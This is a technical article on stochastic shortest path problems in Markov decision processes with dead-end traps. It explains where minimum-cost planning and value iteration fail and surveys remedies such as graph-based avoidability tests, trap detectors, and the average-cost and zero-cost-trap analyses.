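# Avoidable and unavoidable traps in Markov decision processes: where minimum-cost planning fails and what replaces it

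## Reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. In each state, an agent picks an action, incurs a cost and moves to another state with a known probability. Engineers and computer scientists use the model for tasks in which the agent should reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansson and Wahlberg, 2026) lists robot navigation and stochastic routing among the applications.

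Some of these tasks contain traps, states from which no sequence of actions can lead to the goal. A robot that has fallen down a flight of stairs may be in one. The standard theory of minimum-cost planning assumes that there are no traps, and researchers have proposed quite a few ways to extend it to problems that have them. Understanding these extensions requires knowing how the theory works without traps.

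### States, policies and the chance of arriving

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and, for each state, a set of available actions. Taking action a in state s costs c(s, a) and moves the agent to state s′ with probability T(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. One state is the goal. Once there, the agent never leaves and incurs no further cost. If a problem has several goal states, we can merge them into a single state.

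A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the time or on everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, so it can be written as a table with one action per state.

Because of chance, the same policy can produce different runs. A policy's expected cost from s is the average total cost of all runs that start in s, and its goal probability from s is the probability that such a run ever reaches the goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) writes the goal probability as the infinite sum of the probabilities of first reaching the goal after one step, after two steps, and so on. P*(s) is the highest goal probability that any policy achieves from s.

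A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1, even if there is no upper limit on how long it may take. Suppose a door is jammed and each push opens it with probability one half. The policy "keep pushing" may need any number of pushes, but the probability of ten failures in a row is only 1 in 1,024, and the probability of failing forever is zero, so the policy is proper. A policy can also be proper from one state and improper from another, and definitions differ on whether it must reach the goal from every state or only from the starting state.

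### The stochastic shortest path problem

Reaching the goal at the lowest expected total cost is called the stochastic shortest path problem. Most later work builds on *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991), which proved the main results under weaker conditions than before. According to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh first formulated the problem as a "problem of pursuit", in which the aim is to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Eaton and Zadeh treated the positions of the pursuer and target as a single state, which turns a moving target into a fixed goal. Other authors used the names "first passage" and "transient programming", and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added "stochastic shortest path" as a fourth.

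With finitely many states and actions, their theory needs two assumptions:

1. At least one stationary policy is proper from every state.
2. Every improper stationary policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

On a road map, the first assumption means that every junction has a route to the destination. The second means that every loop that misses the destination has positive length, so driving in circles always adds to the total cost. Without it, loops could have negative length, because Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis allow negative costs. Most of the planning literature keeps costs positive.

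The two assumptions ensure that an agent minimising expected cost reaches the goal, even though the objective includes no reward for arriving. Some policy reaches the goal at finite expected cost, and every policy that might wander forever has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Without a proper policy, this guarantee fails. A single trap anywhere in the state space violates the first assumption as written, because no policy is proper from a trap.

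Planning researchers word the second assumption differently. In the version of Kolobov and colleagues, an improper policy must have infinite cost from *every* state where its probability of reaching the goal is below 1, which looks stronger than requiring this of "at least one state". Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, states that the two wordings are equivalent, and the appendix to the 1991 paper contains the core of the argument. Suppose a policy could circle forever inside some group of states at finite total cost. Combining that policy inside the group with a proper policy everywhere else would give an improper policy, because it would never leave the group, yet its expected cost would be finite from every state. Assumption 2 forbids this, so circling forever must have infinite cost, and any state with a positive chance of leading into it must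 have infinite expected cost.

*Faster Heuristic Search Algorithms for Planning with Uncertainty and Full Feedback* (Bonet and Geffner, 2003) guarantees the second assumption more simply, by requiring every action outside the goal to have a positive cost. A finite problem then has a smallest positive cost, and a run that never ends incurs at least that much at every step, so its total cost is infinite. *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2024) also uses positive costs, but it requires a proper policy only from the start state. This weaker requirement allows traps in parts of the problem that a careful agent never enters.

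The assumptions are still in common use. In *Risk-Aware Motion Planning and Control under Unknown Dynamics with Hybrid Observations*, Zhang and Ornik (2026) plan routes for a robot that must cross regions where it gets no position measurements and may leave by the wrong side. They formulate this as a stochastic shortest path problem and adopt what they call the "two standard assumptions". *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) also starts from the 1991 theorem, with rewards instead of costs.

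### The Bellman equation and value iteration

Let V*(s) be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state s. At the goal V* is zero. Everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the immediate cost of the best action plus the expected value of wherever that action leads. Once the values are known, the best policy follows: in each state, take an action that attains the minimum.

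Because V* appears on both sides of the Bellman equation, it can't be computed just by evaluating the right-hand side. Value iteration instead starts from any estimate V, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the new estimate, and repeats. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that, under their assumptions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from every starting estimate, and some stationary proper policy is optimal.

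They also give a two-state problem that can be solved by hand. An agent stands in front of a locked door, with the goal on the other side. It can wait, which costs 1 and changes nothing, or use a key, which costs 2 and always works. Both assumptions hold, because using the key is proper and waiting forever, which is improper, costs 1 per step and so has infinite total cost. If V is the value of standing at the door, each round of value iteration replaces V with the smaller of 1 + V and 2.

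| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three rows end at 2, the cost of the key. The last row also shows that convergence can be slow. While the estimate is below 1, waiting appears to cost less than the key, and each round raises the estimate by only 1. From a starting estimate of −100, the method needs 102 rounds. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use this example to show that the update may not shrink the gap between two estimates, which is why they could prove convergence but not a general rate.

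The locked door involves no chance, so we now replace the key with the jammed door from before, where a push costs 1 and works half the time. The update becomes the smaller of 1 + V and 1 + V/2. Starting from 0, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, halving their distance to 2 each round. The correct value is 2 because the agent needs two pushes on average. Value iteration never reaches it exactly, so in practice we stop when another round would change the estimates by less than a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, that happens after seven rounds, at an estimate of about 1.984. The next round would change the estimate by 0.008, which is half the true error of 0.016.

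The factor of two is the expected number of steps to the goal. Hansen quotes a bound due to Bertsekas under which the error is at most the size of the next change times the expected number of steps under either the optimal policy or the policy that the current estimates recommend, whichever is larger. Here both policies take two steps on average. If the recommended policy is improper, the expected number of steps is infinite for at least one state, and the bound no longer limits the error.

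Discounting, which multiplies each later cost by a further factor below 1, is a common way to avoid infinite totals. Hansen argues that it is a poor substitute when the aim is to reach a goal. In the locked-door example, suppose the key costs 20 instead of 2 and the discount factor is 0.9. Waiting forever then costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. This is less than the cost of the key, so the discounted optimum is to wait at the door forever. Discounting has the same effect as giving every step a 10 percent chance of ending the run at no further cost, so the agent has little reason to get the key.

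### Searching only where it matters

Value iteration updates every state in every round, including states that the agent would never visit. Heuristic search avoids much of this work when the start state is known. It begins with an optimistic estimate for each state, which never exceeds the true lowest cost. It then follows the policy with the lowest estimated cost from the start, and updates only the states that this policy can reach and whose values do not yet satisfy the Bellman equation. These updates raise the estimates towards the true costs, and if another route then has a lower estimate, the search switches to it. The search stops when no state reachable under the current policy needs updating. If one route has a true cost of 12 and the optimistic estimate for another is 15, the search can skip the second route because its true cost is at least 15.

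These algorithms can save a lot of computation, but how much depends on the estimates. Bonet and Geffner tested theirs on a simulated racing car that sometimes skids. On one track with 383,950 states, only 0.25 percent were reachable from the start under the optimal policy. With good estimates, value iteration took 81 seconds and their fastest search took 0.3 seconds, excluding the roughly 73 seconds spent computing the estimates. With every estimate set to zero, which requires no computation, the fastest search took 46 seconds and value iteration took 89. Later algorithms reduce the work further. Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm skips actions as well as states, and they report that it solves problems up to three times faster than the older method it builds on.

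### Two routes

None of the problems so far contains a trap. The next one does, and it is small enough to evaluate under every criterion researchers have proposed for problems with traps.

An agent can take a long or a short route from the start. It incurs the route's cost whether or not it reaches the goal.

| Route | Cost | Probability of reaching the goal | Probability of landing in the trap |
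|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Short | 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

When the agent reaches the goal, the run ends and no more cost is added. In the trap, the agent has a single action, which has a cost of 1 and leaves it in the trap, so its total cost grows by 1 per step forever.

Such choices are fairly common. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city but doesn't remember it until the day of the concert. A business jet costs a lot but will almost certainly arrive in time. A regular flight with a layover is much cheaper, but the person will miss the concert if they miss the connection.

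Neither route is proper, so the first assumption fails at the start state, and we can no longer use expected total cost to decide which route is better. Over a hundred trips, the long route costs 1,000 in fares and gets the agent to the goal about 95 times, while the short route costs 200 and gets it there about 80 times.

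## What counts as a trap, and when it can be avoided

Formally, a trap is a state s for which P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal under any policy, is 0. Most papers, including the one by Kolobov and colleagues, call it a "dead end". Whether the agent can avoid traps depends on where it starts. Traps are avoidable, however many there are, if P*(start) = 1, meaning that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1. If P*(start) is below 1, every policy fails with positive probability, and the traps are unavoidable. In the two-route example, even the safer route reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.95, so the trap is unavoidable.

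In a finite problem, P*(start) can be below 1 only if the agent can reach a trap from the start. If it can't, every state it might visit has some sequence of actions with a positive chance of leading to the goal. Because there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero. An agent that keeps trying such sequences from wherever it lands therefore reaches the goal with probability 1, like the agent pushing the jammed door.

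*Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) uses a small problem called GremlinWorld, in which a gremlin wants to sabotage an aeroplane and survive. It can pick up a screwdriver and a wrench and tweak the plane, which takes three actions and always works. Or it can pick up a hammer and smack the plane, which takes two actions but kills the gremlin 90 percent of the time. Every state with a dead gremlin is a trap. These traps are avoidable because tweaking carries no risk.

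### Notions that are easy to confuse

Kolobov and colleagues call a trap implicit if the agent can still act but nothing it does leads to the goal. For example, a dead gremlin can still pick up tools, because the model doesn't require it to be alive. In an explicit trap, no action is available. A planner can spot an explicit trap by checking the list of actions, but may need a long search to recognise an implicit one. Costs can keep growing in an implicit trap, as in the two-route example, whereas an explicit trap ends the run, so its cost stays finite unless the modeller adds a penalty.

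Whether a state is hopeless can also depend on the policy. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, Otsubo (2024) calls a state a dead end for a policy if that policy never reaches the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy does. An "attention state" is one from which at least one policy has no chance of reaching the goal. The examples from the previous section show that an attention state is not always a trap, and that a start state can have unavoidable traps without being an attention state.

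| State | P* | Trap? | Attention state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, with a key | 1 | No | Yes, because the agent can wait forever |
| Jammed door, where the agent can only push | 1 | No | No |
| Start of the two-route example | 0.95 | No | No, because both routes may succeed |
| Trap of the two-route example | 0 | Yes | Yes |

A loop set is a set of non-goal states in which some policy can stay forever, whether or not any action leads out. The locked door is a loop set with an exit, and the trap in the two-route example is a loop set without one. Some papers call sets like these "traps", but they define the word differently. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) uses it for a set of states in which the policies that currently look best would circle forever, even though other actions may lead out. *Search and Learn* (Steinmetz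 and Hoffmann) uses it for a set of non-goal states that no action leaves. Every state in such a closed set is a trap in the sense used here, but a state in a loop set with an exit may have a goal probability of 1.

An agent can stay out of traps without ever reaching the goal. The agent that waits at the locked door forever, for example, has zero probability of reaching it. Steinmetz and colleagues distinguish planning models that limit only the probability of leaving a set of safe states from models that set a minimum goal probability.

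### Deciding avoidability from the graph

We can tell whether traps are avoidable from which transitions are possible, without computing any probabilities. Consider a delivery robot that starts at its dock and has to reach an office upstairs. Each action costs 1.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | Go to the lift | Lift |
| Dock | Go to the stairs | Stairs |
| Lift | Ride | Office (0.1) or Dock (0.9) |
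| Stairs | Climb | Office (0.999) or Toppled (0.001) |
| Stairs | Wait | Stairs |
| Toppled | Spin wheels | Toppled |

The test repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Delete every state from which the remaining actions offer no path to the goal.
2. Delete every action that might lead to a deleted state.

In the first round, only Toppled has no path to the office, so we delete it and the action of climbing. In the second round, the robot can only wait at Stairs, so we delete Stairs and then the action of going there. Dock, Lift and Office remain, and all of them have a path to the office, so the test ends. The start state is among them, so the traps are avoidable.

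The deletions are safe because a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1 can't use any deleted action. Such an action could lead to a state from which success is no longer certain. The goal can be reached with probability 1 from every surviving state, for a similar reason as before. Suppose n non-goal states survive and the smallest nonzero transition probability among the surviving actions is q. An agent that always takes the first step of a shortest surviving path reaches the goal within n steps with probability at least qⁿ from any surviving state. The probability that it has not arrived after kn steps is therefore at most (1 − qⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

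The size of q affects how long the robot takes but not whether it arrives. The robot needs ten tries on average by lift, or 20 actions, compared with two actions by the stairs. The traps would still be avoidable if the lift reached the right floor only once in a million rides, but we would have to delete the stairs even if the robot toppled only once in a billion climbs.

A new transition, however unlikely, can make avoidable traps unavoidable. Suppose that one ride in a million drops the robot down the shaft and leaves it toppled. The first round now deletes riding as well as climbing, and the second deletes Dock, Lift and Stairs, so the traps are unavoidable. Yet a robot that keeps trying the lift still has a goal probability of about 0.99999. "Unavoidable" can therefore describe a negligible risk or a large one, and telling them apart requires computing P*, which a later section explains.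 Avoidability also depends on the start state. In the original version, a robot that starts at the stairs with no way back faces an unavoidable trap, even though Stairs is not a trap.

Planning researchers call a policy that passes this test a "strong cyclic plan", and according to Steinmetz and colleagues, one exists exactly when the goal can be reached with probability 1. The test must consider all the possible results of an action together. All-outcomes determinization, a common shortcut in planning, turns each result into a separate action, so "climb" becomes one action that reaches the office and another that topples the robot. Kolobov and colleagues explain that the resulting problem has a plan from a state exactly when some run from that state could reach the goal. The shortcut therefore identifies traps correctly, but it can't show whether they are avoidable, because the planner can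 choose the version of climbing that reaches the office.

### A formal class of problems with avoidable traps

Kolobov and colleagues define a class of stochastic shortest path problems with avoidable dead ends, which has three conditions:

1. The start state is known.
2. At least one policy is proper from the start state.
3. Every policy that is improper from the start state has infinite expected cost from there.

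The second condition is avoidability itself, and it replaces the older requirement of a policy that is proper from every state.

The third condition is needed because minimising cost doesn't by itself keep the agent out of traps. Suppose that spinning the wheels cost nothing. The stairs would then cost 2 in total whether or not the robot toppled, while the lift would still cost 20 on average. The minimum-cost policy would take the stairs, even though another policy reaches the goal with probability 1. An explicit trap causes the same problem if the run ends there at no further cost. If every action in the trap has a positive cost, any policy that might topple the robot has infinite expected cost, so the minimum-cost policy takes the lift.

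### Two benchmark problems

Triangle Tireworld, a benchmark from the International Probabilistic Planning Competition, has avoidable traps. A car has to cross a triangular network of one-way roads, and any drive may end in a flat tyre. The driver can change the tyre if a spare is available, but otherwise the car is stranded. The short route has too few spares, while a longer route has enough to deal with every flat. If half of all drives ended in a flat tyre, a car that had to pass five stops without a spare would get past them all with probability 1/32, whereas a car on the long route would still reach the goal with probability 1. Because the roads are one-way, the car can't start on the short route and then turn back.

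In Exploding Blocks World, an agent has to rearrange stacks of blocks, any of which may explode while it works. When the goal requires block 4 to be on block 8, the agent is in a trap if block 8 explodes before block 4 is on it, or if block 4 explodes before the agent has picked it up. An exploded block on top of others can also create a trap, because the agent can't move it to reach the blocks below. Kolobov and colleagues tested six problems from this domain and 15 from Drive, in which an agent may die while driving through a town with traffic lights. They report that most problems in both domains have unavoidable traps.

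Success rates in simulations can suggest whether a problem has a safe plan, but they can't prove it. Kolobov (2013), in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty*, reports that the ReTrASE planner had a perfect success rate on Triangle Tireworld, as we would expect where a safe plan exists. It also reached the goal in every run on an Exploding Blocks World problem from the 2004 competition. That problem may have a safe plan too, but a goal probability slightly below 1 could easily produce the same result in a limited number of runs. The graph test would settle the question if we could list all the states.

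### Recognising traps among too many states to list

In most planning benchmarks, the graph of states is far too large to build, even though the problem's description is short. Planners usually describe a state by a set of yes-or-no variables, such as "the gremlin is alive" or "the gremlin has the hammer". GremlinWorld has five variables and therefore 32 possible states, while a problem with 100 variables has more than 10³⁰.

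Deciding whether even a single state has any path to the goal is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding a plan in the split problem, which ignores the probabilities, is just as hard.

Planners have tended to detect traps in one of two ways. Some use a quick estimate of the distance to the goal, which misses many traps, and then waste time exploring the states beyond them. Others run a complete deterministic planner from each new state, which is reliable but slow. In one experiment by Kolobov and colleagues, showing that a state was a trap took more than four times as long, on average, as finding a plan from a state that had one.

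SixthSense, the alternative from Kolobov and colleagues, learns conditions that guarantee a trap, which they call "nogoods". For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down can't finish its task, whatever its location and the angle of its wheels. A planner can use this condition to identify millions of traps by checking a single variable.

To find these conditions, SixthSense first works backwards through successful plans to collect conditions that guarantee a path to the goal exists. In one such plan, the gremlin picks up the hammer, smacks the plane and happens to survive. Just before the smack, the gremlin must be alive and have the hammer. Before picking up the hammer, it only needs to be alive. So any state with a living gremlin has some path to the goal, and a condition that guarantees a trap must include the gremlin being dead.

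In larger problems, SixthSense starts with about 100 conditions that guarantee a path to the goal and builds a candidate trap condition that contradicts all of them. When it can choose between facts, it favours those that are common in the traps the planner has already run into. As few as ten known traps can be enough. Because the 100 conditions are only a sample, the candidate may still be wrong, so SixthSense tests it on a few artificial states in which most of the other variables are both true and false. These states satisfy the preconditions of more actions than any real state could. If a fast, optimistic test shows that the goal is out of reach even from these states, the candidate is correct. SixthSense then drops every part of the candidate that the proof doesn't need, so that it covers more states.

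This check never accepts a false condition, although it may reject a true one. Accepting a false condition could lead a planner to classify a useful state incorrectly as a trap and discard the only safe route.

On the largest problems, SixthSense cut memory use by up to 90 percent and running time by 30 to 50 percent. On small problems solved in a few seconds, it sometimes took more time than it saved. In Drive, one condition is enough to identify the traps, that the agent is dead, and SixthSense always found it from ten traps. In a hard Exploding Blocks World problem, 15 learned conditions identified 77 percent of the 79,623 traps that the planner encountered. With these conditions, ReTrASE took about 5.5 hours to find a policy as good as the one it found in 12 hours without them. SixthSense does less well when the traps share a condition such as "there is an exploded block somewhere above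 this one". Expressing this with yes-or-no variables requires a separate condition for each arrangement of blocks, and each arrangement is too rare to learn from.

Simpler detectors can also make a large difference. Steinmetz and colleagues considered SixthSense too complex to reimplement, so they used standard distance estimates from deterministic planning instead. On 15 Exploding Blocks World problems, their best search method could compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal for five without a trap detector, and for all 15 with one that took little computation. The detector made little difference in most other domains with repeatable states, and a more elaborate one didn't help with Exploding Blocks World.

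How well learned conditions work depends heavily on the problem. Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested their learning method on deterministic tasks whose start state is a trap, so the planner must prove that no plan exists. When the search has exhausted a group of states without finding a way out, the method keeps only the facts needed to show that the group is closed. On 325 tasks with limited resources such as fuel or money, this raised the number of proofs found within 30 minutes from 34 to 304. On 327 tasks from a competition on unsolvable problems, the number fell from 131 to 129. In some puzzles, the learned conditions applied only to states the search had already visited, so the time spent learning them was wasted.

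All these methods assume that the planner knows which transitions are possible. A later section covers traps in environments the planner has not yet explored.

### When resources run out

Limited resources can also turn avoidable traps into unavoidable ones. Steinmetz and colleagues study problems in which the agent has a fixed budget for its actions. They add the remaining budget to the description of each state and count the goal as reached only if the agent has stayed within budget. If the agent has not reached the goal and its remaining budget is too small for any action, it is in a trap, even if its location would be safe without the budget.

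Suppose the delivery robot, in the version with the harmless lift, has a battery that lasts for 40 actions, so it can't keep trying the lift until a ride succeeds. The best policy is to try the lift up to 19 times, which takes 38 actions, and to use the last two actions for the stairs. This policy fails only if all 19 rides fail and the robot then topples, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁹ × 0.001, or about 1 in 7,400. A larger battery lowers that probability, but never to zero if the battery is finite. The best action at the dock depends on how much of the battery the robot has used, so the policy is cost-dependent.

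In Triangle Tireworld, a large enough budget preserves the safe plan. The roads are one-way, so the long route has a maximum cost, even with a flat tyre at every opportunity. But Steinmetz and colleagues set budgets between one and two times the minimum cost of reaching the goal with perfect luck, and in this version reaching the goal is no longer certain.

An agent can run out of attempts too. Steinmetz and colleagues also model an attacker trying to break into a computer network. The attacker can try each exploit only once, because repeating it on the same machine would produce the same result. The jammed door was harmless because every push had a fresh chance of opening it. If one push settled whether the door would ever open, a failed push would leave the agent in a trap.

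## Why minimum-cost dynamic programming breaks down

How the standard theory fails depends on whether the agent can avoid the traps and on what it costs to stay in one. The trap in the two-route example is unavoidable and costs 1 per step, so its Bellman equation is

V(trap) = 1 + V(trap)

No finite number satisfies this equation. Infinity does, and it is also the true cost, because an agent in the trap pays 1 per step forever. The equation for the start then becomes

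V(start) = min(10 + 0.05 · ∞, 2 + 0.2 · ∞)

Both terms are infinite, so both routes attain the minimum. Any two routes that risk a trap where costs keep accumulating tie in the same way, even if one fails once in a billion trips and the other fails every time.

### Value iteration on the two routes

Starting from an estimate of zero for every state, value iteration produces these numbers:

| Round | Estimate for the trap | Start, by the long route | Start, by the short route | Cheaper route |
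|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | Short |
| 2 | 2 | 10.05 | 2.2 | Short |
| 10 | 10 | 10.45 | 3.8 | Short |
| 54 | 54 | 12.65 | 12.6 | Short |
| 55 | 55 | 12.7 | 12.8 | Long |
| 100 | 100 | 14.95 | 21.8 | Long |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.95 | 201.8 | Long |

The estimate for the start is the smaller of the two route values, and it grows without bound. The recommended route changes only once, when the trap's estimate passes about 53.3, because the short route saves 8 but adds 0.15 to the probability of failure (8/0.15 ≈ 53.3).

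If the estimates start at zero, then after k rounds they equal the lowest expected cost over the first k steps. The short route is therefore best over 50 steps, and the long route is best over 60. The original problem doesn't specify a number of steps, so the recommendation depends on how many rounds the planner has time to run. It also depends on the starting estimates. If the estimate for the trap started at 1,000, the planner would recommend the long route from the first round.

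According to *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013), value iteration from zero always rises to the optimal cost when no cost is negative, even where the optimal cost is infinite. Value iteration therefore computes the right values here, but they can't be used to rank the routes.

### Comparing how fast the cost grows

Both routes have infinite cost, but their costs grow at different rates. In the table, the short route's value rises by 0.2 per round and the long route's by 0.05. Each rate is the probability of failure multiplied by the trap's cost per step.

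The average-cost criterion ranks policies by these rates, which are the expected cost over the first k steps divided by k, as k grows. Value iteration can compute the lowest possible average. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that dividing the estimates after k rounds by k approximates this average with an error at most proportional to 1/k. In the table, 59.95 divided by 1,000 is about 0.06, close to 0.05.

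The paper also warns that this convergence doesn't guarantee a good policy. A safer sign is that the increase per round has settled at the best average. In the two-route example, this happens from round 56 on, when the estimate for the start state rises by exactly 0.05 each round.

Zurek and Chen (2025) explain in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* that an optimal policy under the average-cost criterion must steer towards the best of the problem's connected components and then perform well there. Here the components are the goal, which has an average cost of zero, and the trap, which has an average cost of 1. If all traps have the same cost per step and the agent can't stay outside the goal and the traps at a lower average cost, the policy with the lowest average cost also has the highest probability of reaching the goal.

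When traps have different per-step costs, minimising average cost can favour a route that is more likely to end in a trap. Suppose the short route ends in a trap with probability 0.2 and the long route with probability 0.05, and their traps cost 0.2 and 1 per step, respectively. The short route then has an average cost of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, compared with 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the long route, so it is preferred even though it fails four times as often.

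The average also doesn't reflect the cost of the route, because any one-off cost divided by k shrinks to zero as k grows. Two routes with the same risk of ending in the same trap have the same average cost, even if one costs 10 and the other costs 10 million. When traps are avoidable, every proper policy has an average cost of zero, so the criterion doesn't distinguish a direct route from a long detour.

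### Avoidable traps still upset value iteration

The expected-cost criterion itself is sound when traps are avoidable. For the delivery robot from the previous section, the minimum-cost policy is to keep trying the lift, which has an expected cost of 20 from the dock. The stairs have an infinite expected cost because the robot has a one-in-a-thousand risk of toppling on them.

Value iteration has trouble finding this policy because it updates every state. The estimate for Toppled rises by 1 per round, and the estimate for Stairs soon rises by 0.001 per round. If the planner is set to stop only when all the estimates settle, it never stops. As Kolobov points out, restricting the updates to states the robot can reach from the dock doesn't help, because Toppled is one of them.

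Watching only the dock's estimate is worse. It is 2 after two rounds and 2.001 after three, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.01 would stop after the third round and send the robot up the stairs. If it kept going, the estimate would rise by 0.001 per round, and the lift would become the cheaper option only when the estimate was close to 20. This would take about 18,000 rounds because the stairs initially appear to save 18.

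Kolobov and colleagues wrote in 2012 that, to their knowledge, detecting which sequences of estimates diverge was an unsolved problem. A planner that can list all the states doesn't need to detect divergence, because the graph test from the previous section deletes Toppled and Stairs before value iteration begins. The remaining problem satisfies both standard assumptions, and the dock's estimate converges to 20.

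Bertsekas and Yu analyse another option, which is to let the agent stop in any state for a fixed cost. Every value is then finite, and if the fixed cost is high enough, the values that were already finite don't change. For the robot, the fixed cost must be at least 18,000 for this to hold. A later section examines such give-up actions as a separate criterion.

### Which search algorithms cope

Heuristic search can succeed where value iteration doesn't, because it only has to settle the values of states that its current policy can reach. Suppose all the estimates for the robot start at zero. The search first chooses the stairs, so it has to keep updating Toppled. These updates gradually raise the estimated cost of the stairs until it exceeds that of the lift, and the search switches to the lift. Toppled is then unreachable, so the search no longer has to update it or establish that its cost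 is infinite.

Kolobov turned this into a proof. The estimates start at or below the true costs, and no update raises them above the true costs. Each update also raises some estimate by at least the tolerance. States on the optimal policy have finite costs, so the search can't go on forever. The proof requires that the search doesn't neglect any unsettled state that stays reachable under its current policy. Several well-known algorithms fail this requirement when there are traps:

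| Algorithm | How it works | With avoidable traps |
|---|---|---|
| LAO* | Evaluates each candidate policy fully before improving it | Evaluation never ends if the policy may enter a trap |
| ILAO* | Updates the states of the candidate policy once, then checks for a better policy | Converges without changes |
| RTDP | Simulates runs and updates the states along the way | A run that enters a trap may never end |
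| LRTDP | Works like RTDP, but also marks settled states as solved and ends runs there | Same problem as RTDP, because a trap never settles |

The remedy for LAO* is to cap the number of rounds it spends evaluating a policy, and for RTDP and LRTDP it is to cap the length of a run. Kolobov notes that convergence is guaranteed in advance only if the run cap is at least the number of states, because some relevant state may be that many steps away. But in a large problem, such long runs waste a lot of time.

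Even with a suitable cap, RTDP can be very slow on a problem as small as the robot's, which has five states. A five-action run in which the robot goes to the stairs and topples updates Toppled three times, but only one climb in a thousand topples the robot. Toppled needs about 18,000 updates, which would take about six million runs.

Better starting estimates avoid most of this work. The estimates must not exceed the true costs, but the true cost of a trap is infinite, so any estimate for a trap is allowed. A planner with a trap detector can set the estimate for Toppled to infinity as soon as it finds the state, and the search then rejects the stairs almost immediately.

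None of this helps when traps are unavoidable, because every policy the search could switch to may also end in a trap. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) confirmed in experiments that neither value iteration nor LRTDP converged on an Exploding Blocks World problem or a Triangle Tireworld problem. In this Tireworld problem, unlike the version with a safe long route, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal was reportedly very slightly below 1.

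### Traps that cost nothing

If the trap in the two-route example had zero cost, the expected costs would be finite. The long route would cost 10 and the short route 2, so the minimum-cost policy would take the short route. If there were also a third action that cost 1 and led straight into the trap, it would have the lowest expected cost, and the minimum-cost policy would choose it even though it has no chance of reaching the goal.

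The first assumption fails whenever there is a trap. The second also fails here, and this is the main problem because that assumption normally penalizes failure by requiring improper policies to have infinite cost.

Teichteil-Königsbuch gives an example with a zero-cost trap. One action costs 1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.95, while another costs −1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.05. Some runs need a further action, which also costs 1. The expected costs are 1.1 and −0.9, so the minimum-cost policy chooses the second action and nearly always fails. The negative cost isn't essential to the example, because the policy would make the same choice if the second action cost anything less than 1.

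Free traps also make value iteration depend on its starting estimates. The Bellman equation for a free trap is V(trap) = V(trap), which every number satisfies, so the trap's estimate never changes and in effect acts as the penalty for failure. If it starts at 0, the planner chooses the short route. If it starts at 100, the planner chooses the long route, which appears to cost 15 while the short one appears to cost 22.

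Bertsekas and Yu study this kind of ambiguity in an even smaller problem. It is equivalent to the locked door from the first section, with waiting made free. The key still costs 2, so each round replaces V with the smaller of V and 2:

| Starting estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | What the final number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Cost of waiting forever |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Cost of no stationary policy |
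| 10 | 2 | 2 | Cost of using the key |
| −2 | −2 | −2 | Less than any policy can achieve |

When waiting cost 1, value iteration reached 2 from every starting estimate. Now that waiting costs 0, every number up to 2 solves the Bellman equation, and value iteration stops at the first solution it reaches. The lowest cost over all policies is 0, but the lowest cost over proper policies, which open the door, is 2.

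Bertsekas and Yu show how to find the second number. They assume that some policy is proper from every state and that the optimal costs are finite. Value iteration then converges to the lowest cost over proper policies from any starting estimate that is at least that high in every state. They prove this by adding a small positive cost to every step, which gives waiting forever an infinite cost and so restores the second assumption. They then let the added cost shrink towards zero. The starting estimate of 10 in the table is high enough for this result.

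This repairs free loops that the agent can leave, but not free traps, because no policy is proper from a trap. For problems without negative costs, Bertsekas and Yu use a different method that also handles traps. They merge all states whose optimal cost is zero with the goal. If the optimal costs are finite, the new problem satisfies the standard assumptions, and value iteration converges from any starting estimate.

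A simple elimination procedure finds these states. It starts with every state that has a free action and repeatedly removes any state if every one of its free actions might lead outside the set. If the toppled robot could spin its wheels for free, Toppled would stay in the set along with the office, so the method would merge the two and send the robot up the stairs.

This is mathematically correct. An agent in a free trap incurs no further cost, just like an agent at the goal, so a criterion based only on cost treats them the same. If we care which one the agent reaches, we have to change the costs or the criterion.

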